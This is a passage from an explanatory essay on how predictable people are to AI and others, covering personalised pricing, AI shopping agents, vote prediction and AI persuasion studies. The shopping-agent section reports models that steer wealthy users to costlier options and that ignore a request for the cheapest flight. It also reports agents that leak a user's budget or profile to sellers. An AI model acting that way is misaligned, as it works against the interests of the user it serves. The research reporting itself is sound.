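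This behavior probably isn't shrewd bargaining. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals, including ones they might later make themselves. Accepting every offer would have earned these participants money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later, but they still rejected unfair ones. Kool had already suggested, in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that people might not be thinking much about future consequences.

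A system that learned from these responders would overestimate how much they normally demand, and so would make them better offers. If the habit lasts, the estimate becomes accurate because the responders have become tougher bargainers. They then get better offers from anyone who can predict their demands, but lose more deals with everyone else.

#### Steering the recommendations

Users of recommender systems seem to be more deliberate. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. Some were told that the system would learn mainly from their likes and dislikes, and others that it would learn mainly from how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs per session, compared with 6.4 in the second. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so the choice of songs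 doesn't explain the difference.

People also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes if they expected personal recommendations at the end than if they thought the study was about the public's taste. They skipped more songs within the first five seconds, too. Cen and colleagues take this as evidence that people were planning ahead and not just doing what the experimenters seemed to want.

Pressing "like" more often when likes affect recommendations is closer to communicating a preference than to hiding it. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, by a band they loved, to get more punk recommendations. Others try to hide their preferences by browsing in private mode or keeping several accounts, and one described trying to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by liking videos they disliked and leaving unwanted ones playing in an empty room. About 47% of participants described adjusting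 their behaviour on real platforms with future recommendations in mind. That figure is rough because it comes from ChatGPT classifying their written answers ten times, and the results varied a lot.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) is a theoretical analysis of how such behaviour affects a platform. The behaviour can help the platform at first, if users and platform want much the same thing, because users give the system cues it would otherwise miss. But users are then choosing their clicks partly to influence one particular algorithm, so those clicks can mislead anyone who uses them to predict behaviour under another. A platform might respond by tracking something users aren't thinking about, such as how long they pause on a post, until users learn to fake that too. Cen and colleagues recommend giving users less reason to act strategically, for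 instance by letting them choose between algorithms or say directly what they want.

Strategic clicking may therefore protect people better against outsiders who buy their data than against the platform, which can keep adjusting. Neither paper measured how much harder people become to predict when they click strategically. Such clicking can itself be easy to predict, as when someone likes every punk song in order to hear more punk.

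### Whether prediction itself takes away freedom

Some writers think being predicted can harm people even if it costs them no money. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes one version of this argument in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019). People form their sense of who they are partly from how others see and address them. Other people's expectations never fully determine that sense, because language is ambiguous and each side can only guess what the other expects. This leaves a person with several possible identities, and Hildebrandt thinks finding a way between them develops the person's agency.

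Hildebrandt argues that when a machine-learning system produces one interpretation of a person, whoever uses the system arranges that person's options to fit it. If this happens consistently enough, other possibilities are no longer available to the person. The interpretation doesn't have to be correct, as long as somebody acts on it. Hildebrandt calls the self "incomputable" because any computation about a person could have come out differently, not because people have a hidden core that data can't reach. Hildebrandt proposes letting the people affected challenge how these systems work, rather than abandoning machine learning.

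In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff claims a "right to the future tense", which the glossary *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff* traces to freedom of the will and the openness of the future. In *The goal is to automate us* (2019), Zuboff describes companies that turn records of behaviour into "prediction products" and trade them in a market. Hafermalz (2021), in a review of the book, describes the aim as using personal data to determine what people do. A company that sells predictions has a motive to do this, because steering people towards the predicted choice makes the prediction more accurate.

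Friends and relatives predict each other all the time, and nobody seems less free as a result. People even want to be predictable in some ways, such as in keeping their promises. A correct forecast doesn't remove an option by itself. A woman whose husband knows she will order the lamb can still order the fish. A flat buyer loses the chance to pay £310,000 only when the seller uses a forecast of what the buyer will pay to hold out for more, and a spouse selling the flat could do the same.

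This objection succeeds against the claim that prediction alone takes away freedom. It is weaker against Hildebrandt and Zuboff, whose arguments depend on what companies do with their predictions. Friends also accept correction and can usually be predicted in return.

Naito and Shirado's experiments give Hildebrandt some support, because an imaginary prediction was enough to change what people did. Human experts' predictions also influenced people more than an AI's did, so prediction by friends and other people may not be as harmless as the objection assumes. Naito and Shirado point out that families and communities have long shaped behaviour through what they expect.

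The results are good evidence that some people will limit themselves when they think a machine has predicted them, at least when doing so costs a dollar. They don't show a loss of freedom in a strict sense, because both options stayed open, more than half of the people in the AI groups took the extra dollar, and their beliefs about free will had no detectable connection with their choice.

The experiments also involve only people who know, or believe, that they have been predicted. A buyer who doesn't know that software chose a price of £329,000 for them will still pay more, but they can't defy the prediction or mislead the system, and they won't feel any less free.

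## Personalised prices and shopping agents

A seller would need a very accurate estimate of a buyer's limit to ask £329,000 of someone who would pay £330,000. Most sellers have only rougher estimates. The best evidence of what rough estimates are worth to a seller comes from a pricing experiment at a recruiting website and a simulation based on people's web browsing.

### Prices for employers at ZipRecruiter

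ZipRecruiter charges employers a monthly fee to match them with job seekers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes two experiments at the company in 2015. The customers were small businesses, typically with fewer than 50 employees, and the standard price was $99 a month. In the first experiment, the researchers showed each of 7,867 new customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Of those shown $99, 24% signed up, compared with 11% of those shown $399.

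Before seeing a price, customers filled in a form about their business and the job they were hiring for, including its location and any medical benefits. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables and used them to estimate how each customer's chance of signing up would fall as the price rose. They then calculated the most profitable single price to charge everyone and the most profitable price for each customer.

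| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected revenue per customer shown a price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | $99 | $25.09 | not reported |
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

It costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve an extra customer, so revenue is a good guide to profit. Personalised prices earned 19% more than the best single price. But about two thirds of the total gain over the old price came from learning that customers in general would pay more, which requires no personal data.

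In the second experiment, new customers saw a price of $99, $249 or a personalised price capped at $499. Average revenue was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices, close to the model's predictions. Personalised prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

The model predicted poorly who would sign up. It was right for 77% of customers outside its training data, but guessing that nobody would sign up would have been right about as often if the ten price groups were similar in size. The model could still raise profits because the best price depends on how likely a customer is to accept each price. A customer with a 20% chance of paying $300 and one with a 5% chance will both probably refuse, but the seller should charge them different prices.

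#### Who paid less

Personalised prices were below $327, the most profitable single price, for 63% of customers, so most would have paid less than under that price. But every personalised price was above the old price of $99, and the median was $277, more than the $249 that ZipRecruiter later charged. Dubé and Misra compare with $327 because they expect a mature company to find its most profitable price eventually. That is reasonable in theory, but ZipRecruiter settled on a lower price.

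Personalised pricing reduced consumer surplus by 25% compared with the single price of $327, and customers as a group lost more than three times what ZipRecruiter gained. Here the seller's estimate directly sets the price, whereas predictable fund managers may earn less for reasons unrelated to anyone predicting them. The 25% figure is uncertain because about a quarter of the personalised prices were above $399, the highest price the researchers had tested.

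Compared with charging everyone $327, personalised prices capped at $499 reduced consumer surplus by only 2%, while ZipRecruiter still earned 8% more. Most of the harm from uncapped prices therefore came from charging a minority of customers very high prices. Compared with charging everyone $249, the capped prices still reduced consumer surplus by 11%.

### Browsing histories and Netflix

*Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016) simulated personalised prices for Netflix in 2006, when it rented DVDs by post. The data covered the demographics of 61,312 computer users and their visits to 4,788 websites. Shiller used these to estimate how likely each person was to subscribe, and from that how much they would pay. The estimates implied, for example, that Netflix should charge more to people who visited Amazon or Wikipedia.

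In Shiller (2020), prices based on browsing data raised simulated profit by 12.99%, compared with 0.25% for prices based only on demographics. The gains were 14.55% and 0.30% in an earlier version of the paper. Browsing data was useful because it distinguished between people with similar demographics.

In the 2016 version, consumer surplus fell by 1.79%. The median person's price was 4% lower than under Netflix's usual pricing, and at least three quarters of people would have paid less. But one person in a hundred would have paid at least 17% more, and the highest price was 63% above the usual one.

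These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Netflix's prices didn't vary in the data, so Shiller inferred how people would react to other prices by assuming that Netflix had already chosen the most profitable markup. The 14.55% increase is also relative to a small profit, about $65 million on revenue of $997 million, so the gain would have been less than $10 million, or about 1% of revenue.

Both studies predate today's language models. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published by Microeconomic Insights, summarises newer estimates for a ride-hailing platform on which drivers bid for passengers. If the platform instead set fares according to each passenger's sensitivity to price and waiting time, its profit would be about 8% higher than with uniform pricing. Consumer surplus would be 2% to 3% lower, but 62.5% of passengers would be better off. These prices are also simulated.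 A field experiment in which a current language model estimates what each customer will pay would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

The results are similar at all three companies, with most buyers gaining a little and a minority losing more than the others gain. The same thing happened in the earlier example of evenly spread values once the seller could sort buyers into four or more groups.

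### What a shopper's description gives away

ZipRecruiter asked its customers questions and Shiller relied on tracking, but an AI shopping agent gives sellers another way to learn what someone would pay. The agent needs some description of its user to shop well, and anything it says or asks while shopping can reflect that description.

*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested how much a seller could learn this way. One copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, shopped for wireless headphones. A second copy played a shop assistant selling five products priced from $49.99 to $399.99. A third then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

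Some of the buying agents received a description of a shopper but no budget. The researchers wrote six descriptions, from a graduate student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile, and gave each an intended spending limit between $50 and $500, which no model saw in these conversations. Other agents received one of the same limits as a budget, with strict instructions to keep it secret. The researchers ran 60 conversations for each description and 60 for each budget.

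| What the buying agent had | What the third model read | Rise in estimate for each extra $1 in the limit | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description | The whole conversation | $1.00 | $48 |
| A description | The conversation without personal details | $0.93 | $50 |
| A description with no words about money | The whole conversation | $0.85 | $58 |
| A secret budget | The whole conversation | $0.21 | $92 |

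The agents revealed fairly little about their secret budgets. These ranged from $50 to $500, but the average estimates ranged only from $111 to $222. The user descriptions led the agents to reveal much more. The student's agent asked whether it made sense to go from $50 to $90, while the audiophile's asked technical questions and didn't object to $399.99. Neither agent disobeyed an instruction, since each was shopping as its user might.

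Alavi and Nozari conclude that the agent leaks information through how it shops, not just through what it says about its user. The test without personal details supports this, but not conclusively. In the student's conversation, for example, the agent said it was shopping for a student, and the assistant recommended the $49.99 pair. Deleting the word "student" afterwards leaves the recommendation in place, and that still gives a clue to what the assistant was told.

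A bigger limitation is that the shoppers were invented, so the third model was estimating the limit the researchers had in mind when they wrote each description. Even then, its average estimates for three descriptions with an intended limit of $300 were $290, $386 and $480. Real people who fit the same description also have different limits, and a student with rich parents may happily pay $300. The study is good evidence that a conversation reveals what type of shopper an agent represents, but it can't show how well a seller could find one person's limit.

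The estimates did not make anyone pay more, because the assistant never saw them. A seller who charged the estimated amount would often have lost the sale. The average estimate for the student was $88, well above the intended $50, though a few real sales would help a seller correct the error.

### An agent that steers its own user

A buyer's agent can also make shopping more expensive without giving the seller any information. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models access to the profiles and emails of 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each agent chose five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science.

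The requests didn't mention money unless the researchers were testing a stated preference. A typical one was "I have a meeting in Chicago". The table shows how much more the recommended options cost on average when the user was wealthy.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
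| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with enough valid results. Most of the effect came from wealthy users getting more expensive recommendations. The flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those recommended without personal information, and the flights recommended to poorer users cost $51 less.

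This doesn't obviously harm anyone. A wealthy user may well prefer a direct flight and a better seat, and a human assistant might assume so too. A request for the cheapest flight is a clearer test. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to follow that request, recommending flights that cost $336 on average to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. With GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20.

#### What reduced the gap

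Blocking the agents' access to financial information reduced the gap on flights to less than $20 in the more capable models. Blocking other information mostly didn't narrow the gaps, and sometimes widened them. When GPT-5.5 couldn't look up a user's employment, its insurance gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the model gave more weight to the financial information it still had.

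Agents could also infer wealth from emails alone, and reading fewer emails could widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap on flights was $248 after it opened two emails but $59 when it had the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern, and when limited to two emails it nearly always opened the two about finances. With only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap. To limit the gap, a user would therefore need to keep financial emails away from the agent, not just reduce the number it can read.

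A firm price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This was partly because the researchers set the limit so that only the cheapest quarter of the list qualified, which left little room for a gap.

### Sellers that settle too soon

Leaked information helps a seller only if the seller can use it to charge more. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) tested language models at selling optional extras for a Mercedes sedan, such as leather seats and better headlights, to 7,500 simulated buyers with hidden limits. The model received each buyer's age and income bands, household situation and main use for the car, and had up to five rounds to agree a price.

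| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit, counting failed deals as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | $6,749 |
| Random offers | 58% | $6,572 |
| Start high and gradually concede | 73% | $14,774 |

The models almost always agreed to a deal in the first round. The best of them earned barely more than a seller making random offers, and less than half as much as a simple rule that started at about 2.2 times the list price and gradually lowered its offer. A longer explanation of the task made DeepSeek V4 Flash even more inclined to settle and cut its average profit to $4,143.

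This defeat is less meaningful than it looks because the simulated buyers were odd. If each option was equally likely, the average set of extras had a list price of about $13,700 and cost the seller half of that. Charging the list price would therefore have earned about $6,850 a deal, almost exactly what DeepSeek V4 Flash earned. The gradual rule earned over $20,000 on each successful deal, which means its buyers typically paid about twice the list price, whereas real buyers can look up what Mercedes charges for extras.

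The models may therefore have been behaving like ordinary car dealers in a world where buyers would pay far more than usual. Lei's results do show that they did little to find each buyer's limit. Lei also ran the three main models with reasoning switched off. A stronger model with reasoning on did no better, but it played only 100 games.

As in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining tests, training would probably make these sellers much tougher, so buyers shouldn't count on them staying this generous.

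### Whether an agent hides its user

In principle, a shopping agent could make it much harder for a shop to learn about its user. It could visit without the user's browsing history, ask the same questions for everyone and ignore a countdown clock. Alavi and Nozari's secret-budget agents came fairly close to this, making a buyer with $500 to spend look much like one with $300.

But an agent given only a budget may choose badly, because it has no information about whether the headphones are for long flights or the gym. Alavi and Nozari suggest three ways to keep some of the benefits of a description. A separate service could rewrite it as a generic request before it reaches the shop's agent. The user's agent could present its user differently from one session to the next. Or a service could shop for many people at once, so that a seller couldn't link a conversation to a particular person. Each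 method gives up some personalisation, and the researchers haven't tested any of them.

The two studies suggest that users should tell an agent what the product is for and leave out their job, home and finances. A firm price limit should help too, but it creates a different risk because it is what a seller most wants to know. Alavi and Nozari note that agents in earlier research often failed to keep budgets secret. They didn't test an agent with both a description and a secret limit, which is probably how many people would want to use one.

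The company that runs a shopping agent may also be able to predict the user's choices. Someone who connects an inbox and a bank account to the agent may become harder for every shop to predict, but very easy for that company to predict. For now, an agent with a full description of its user probably adds another way for that information to leak. Agents could instead help keep it private, but only if their designers treat what the user would pay as information to protect.

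### What companies are known to do

There is little public evidence that companies set prices for individuals. People have long suspected that they do, and *Personalised Pricing* (2025) cites Amazon's random price tests in 2000 and a 2012 Wall Street Journal investigation into websites that varied prices according to information about users. Dubé and Misra wrote that nobody knew how common the practice was.

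In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published preliminary findings from a study of surveillance pricing. Its announcement said that companies used a wide range of personal data to set individual prices. Priyanshu and colleagues note that earlier work on personalised pricing considered signals such as location, demographics, browser history and mouse movements. These findings show what kinds of data companies can use to set prices, but not how many shoppers pay more as a result.

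The best-documented cases concern location. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over prices that differed between its shops and their car parks. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes an investigation in which a television on Target's app cost $499 in one of those places and $599 in the other, though the two articles disagree about which was cheaper. In 2025, a San Francisco news outlet found that hotel booking sites charged more for the same New York rooms when its reporter's browser appeared to be in San Francisco than in Phoenix. These prices depended on where a customer seemed to be, which is much less precise than estimating the most that one person would pay.

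Other claims are harder to check. According to the New York City Council, a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company said that its app charged passengers more when their phone batteries were low. Campaigners accuse the supermarket chain Kroger of surveillance pricing. Kroger tracks its customers' purchases and uses digital price tags, but it says it doesn't change prices according to personal data. Many of the other companies under suspicion also deny the practice.

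Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes. Two shoppers may see different prices because of timing, stock or a random test, and only the company knows which data its software used. Shiller adds that a company can present a personalised price as an automatically applied coupon. The FTC may soon learn more, because in October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to charge some customers more and pay some workers less.

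### Bans and their exceptions

Lawmakers are already acting, before these questions are answered. On 12 November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but the bill had not become law by the following day. In *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, EPIC, a privacy group that testified in support of the bill, urges him to sign it. Seattle's mayor signed a similar ban in October, and Smalley reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have comparable laws. New York's state legislature passed a ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 13 November, and supporters worry that she will weaken it first.

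The main economic objection to a ban is that it also removes discounts for people who can't afford the standard price. CCIA, a technology industry association, argues that personalised pricing mostly means lower prices for price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes. It cites a study by Dubé and Misra. The customers in that study were businesses, but the lower prices did tend to go to smaller firms with fewer employee benefits. On this evidence, Mamdani is wrong to say that people "only stand to lose" from personalised prices. Dubé and Misra also found that limiting the data a seller could use sometimes left customers worse off than full personalisation did. But every personalised scheme they tried left customers as a group worse off than the best single price, so this finding is a better argument against partial limits than against a ban. Tissera (2026), in *Julie Menin's surveillance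 pricing ban passes the council*, reports that the sponsor of New York City's bill rejected objections from companies such as Uber. The bill does allow transparent discounts, including loyalty schemes and lower prices for students and veterans. Shiller calculated that Netflix could have raised its profit by 3.69% by offering personal discounts without raising anyone's price. Those discounts would have depended on browsing history, and it isn't clear that the city's exemption would cover them.

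## Prediction and persuasion of voters and officials

Votes and official decisions are also worth predicting. A campaign can avoid spending money on people whose votes are certain, and a lawyer who can predict a judge's ruling can better decide whether to settle. Campaigns also hope to use a voter's profile to change their mind, which is harder than predicting their vote.

### Guessing votes

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models guess how Americans had voted in three presidential elections, given each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The data came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

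| Election | Voters | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,793 | 82% | 79% |
| 2016 | 1,978 | 83% | 82% |
| 2020 | 5,141 | 85% | 85% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. The respondents had already reported how liberal or conservative they were, which is a good clue to how they voted. Qi and colleagues also excluded non-voters and third-party supporters, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

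The obvious alternative to such a model is to ask people which party they identify with. Suppose 80% of voters name a party, 90% of those vote for its candidate, and guesses about everyone else are right half the time. Asking that one question would then predict 82% of votes correctly (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). These figures are hypothetical, but American exit polls usually show even stronger party loyalty. The profiles in the study didn't include party, so the models may have done little more than infer it from ideology and demographics.

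In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) used a survey on the 2017 German election to predict which of eight options each person had chosen, including not voting. When they scrambled people's party identification in a simple statistical model, its accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points. Scrambling age, the next most useful predictor, reduced accuracy by about a quarter as much. Language models trained on most of the sample did no better than ordinary statistical methods, but they did better when training data were scarcer or came only from students. They might therefore suit a campaign with a short, unrepresentative list of contacts.

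Party is a weaker guide to opinions on particular policies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested models on Brazilians' choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main presidential candidates. The baseline rule assumed that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. Models trained on other choices beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants choosing Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The Columbia team's digital twins, however, did worse on political questions than on questions about personality.

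The American models also relied too much on stereotypes. When Claude was given only a person's gender, it predicted that all the men would support one candidate and all the women the other. Even with the full profile, it predicted a gap between men and women about three times as large as the real one. Leaving gender out of the profile reduced the largest gender error in 2020 by 42%, with no significant loss of accuracy. Repeating the question didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters.

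### Simulating a poll

A campaign sometimes needs to predict only vote totals. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated voters in a Czech election and produced totals close to those of late opinion polls, although its guesses about individuals were noisy. This can happen if the wrong guesses are spread across the parties and cancel out.

These errors often don't cancel out. In Qi and colleagues' study, Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was never off by more than 3.1 points, but its estimate for men was up to 10.6 points too low. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model, to estimate how warmly Americans feel towards various social and political groups. The margins of error should have contained the real average 85% of the time, but did so only 3% of the time.

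A simulated poll can also get every total right even though its individual respondents don't resemble real people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) used 100 questions from the 2024 American election survey. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar answers. They compared these distances with those between real respondents and their nearest real neighbours, concentrating on the respondents who were hardest to match. In the resulting score, 1 means that the simulated respondents are as close to the real ones as another real sample would be, and higher scores are worse.

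Six language models scored between 1.28 and 1.37, covering the real electorate less well than random respondents, who scored 1.25. Kumagae and Kaneko drew the random respondents' answers separately for each question, using the real frequency of each answer. Knowing those frequencies was an advantage, but drawing the answers separately meant that a respondent's opinions on one issue had no connection with their opinions on another. Larger models and more reasoning helped in some cases, but a statistical method that also copied how pairs of answers go together did better than all the models, scoring 1.09.

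A simulated poll therefore poses little threat to any one voter's opacity, because it may predict the result well even if none of its simulated voters closely resembles that voter.

### Using a profile to persuade

The best-known evidence for personalised persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents could see facts about the participant, which Gizmodo lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation.

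When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree with it more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time. (Gizmodo reported that it was 64.4% more persuasive, which is a different claim.) The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 26% to 161% for the increase in odds, or from 56% to 72% for how often GPT-4 was more persuasive.

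In the 2024 preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, GPT-4's lead over people was smaller without the personal facts and could easily have been chance (p = 0.31). A clear lead with the facts and an unclear one without them don't show that the facts made the difference, because both results compare GPT-4 with people. The study had twelve groups of about 75 people each, which is very few for comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts.

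*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Some models received the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. The researchers trained other models using nine further facts, such as age and party.

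| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

Personalisation made the model slightly more persuasive (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64 points), but no method of personalising added more than one point. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8.3 points, so personal information added roughly a twentieth to that.

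Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their design. The headline result for GPT-4 combines the effect of having an AI opponent with the effect of personal information, while Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues separated them. The smaller study also used demographic facts, whereas the larger one relied mostly on people's own accounts of their views. Conversation may also make a profile less necessary. Conversations in the larger study averaged seven turns, so even a model with no profile could respond to views people expressed along the way. The larger study is far better evidence of what personal data adds.

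Other experiments mostly support it. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor holding a conversation was much more persuasive than a single generic message. PsyPost (2026) reports shifts of 2.5 to 4 points in that study. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) still calls the findings on personalisation conflicting, but one of its examples shows that an apparent effect can be misleading. In three experiments on political chatbots, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. The advantage disappeared in a fourth experiment, which had a control group that received no personalised answers.

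Research also suggests that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received coaching. The models' advantage therefore probably didn't come from profiling the listener.

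All of these results concern opinions, but campaigns usually want people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people in Britain to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so personalisation might matter more or less for action than for opinion. The researchers list personalised messages among the things that need retesting.

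They also found that opinions shifted mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign that wants signatures, donations or votes would therefore gain from knowing who already agrees with it. Prediction may be more useful for choosing whom to contact than what to say. Targeting by parties is already nearly universal, according to *Who Do Parties Target?*, which examined 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram adverts from 113 national elections.

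### Judges, legislators and foreign leaders

Officials leave a much longer public record than most voters, which should make them easier to simulate. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) simulated the questions that US Supreme Court justices ask at hearings, so that lawyers could practise answering them. The study used 62 cases from the first half of 2024. Human raters sometimes preferred the simulated questions to the real ones, partly because justices also make dull procedural remarks.

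Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues that came up in the real hearings, but the best covered all parts of an issue only 41% of the time. These figures pool the questions of all nine simulated justices over three runs, so each simulator had 27 attempts at every opening statement. They are good evidence that a model can anticipate what the court will ask about, but weak evidence that it can do so for an individual justice.

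The simulated justices were also far too polite. When the researchers wrote exchanges in which a lawyer suddenly conceded and began arguing for the other side, each simulator left the switch unchallenged more than 90% of the time.

*DRAssist* (2025) describes an older method, by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, that correctly predicted 83% of individual justices' votes from the votes of the other eight justices in the same case, without any other information about the case. A lawyer doesn't have those eight votes before the ruling. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models considered disputes that had divided real judges and agreed with the courts between 46% and 54% of the time. Those models are old, and judging who has the better legal argument is different from forecasting what a court will do.

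Better forecasts might not raise such scores. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues cite Priest and Klein's argument that people settle when the outcome is clear, so the cases that reach court are the ones either side could win. If both sides could predict rulings better, they would settle more of the predictable cases and leave the courts with the hard ones.

Party is again a strong predictor of how legislators vote, and models struggle to improve on it. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models predict how members of the European Parliament voted. The models did better than a rule that always guesses the most common vote in a member's political group, but worse than one that uses how the group voted on that occasion, since members sided with their group about 95% of the time. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025)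 attributes most of its models' mistakes to votes where members broke with their group, which are the ones a lobbyist or party manager would most want to foresee.

A tool for simulating foreign leaders has been announced, but there is no published test of how well AI predicts their choices. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes a tool the CIA developed over two years that lets its analysts question simulated presidents and prime ministers. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer at the time, praised how quickly and cheaply it had put the tool into use, but the report gives no accuracy figures. According to Fortune (2024), Mulchandani had earlier advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend".

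The CIA could test the tool by recording its predictions of a leader's decisions, with probabilities, and scoring them after the leader acts. Collecting enough cases would take years, since leaders make few major decisions and rarely face the same one twice. Any such model also presumably learns in large part from leaders' speeches, which are often meant to mislead foreign governments. The tool may still be useful for rehearsing a meeting, as the simulated justices are for rehearsing a hearing.

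### What a good guess does to the secret ballot

The secret ballot protects voters by making their votes unprovable, so an employer who wants to punish or pay people for how they voted has no evidence of what they did. An accurate enough prediction might replace that evidence without anyone breaking ballot secrecy. Holtdirk and colleagues appeal to ballot secrecy when they say that nobody should use vote predictions to profile or target identifiable people.

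Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, of whom 60% vote for the mayor and 40% for the challenger, the same split as in the rest of the town. The owner supports the mayor and buys a prediction of each worker's vote. The predictions are right for 85% of each candidate's voters, while guessing "mayor" for everyone would be right for 60% of the workers.

| | Model guesses mayor | Model guesses challenger |
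|---|---|---|
| **600 vote for the mayor** | 510 | 90 |
| **400 vote for the challenger** | 60 | 340 |

If the owner refuses to promote anyone the model labels a challenger's voter, 430 people lose their chance of promotion, and the label is right for 79% of them. An owner willing to punish people on suspicion would probably find that good enough. The other 90 voted for the mayor but cannot prove it, because the rule that stops a bullied worker from proving a vote also applies to them.

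However, the owner still can't control how anyone votes, because the prediction depends on things like a worker's age, address and stated opinions. Someone labelled a challenger's voter will miss the promotion however they vote, so they may as well vote as they like. If a promotion is worth £1,000 and the owner could see the ballots, every worker would gain £1,000 by voting for the mayor, but they gain nothing by it when the owner relies on the prediction. The secret ballot therefore still protects workers against bribes and threats, though no longer against discrimination.

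That protection would weaken if the prediction depended on how workers actually voted, for example by using messages they sent on election night. If such a prediction were right 85% of the time however a worker voted, voting for the mayor would raise that worker's chance of promotion from 15% to 85%, an increase worth £700. A prediction with 85% accuracy can therefore give almost no power over votes or a great deal, depending on where its data come from.

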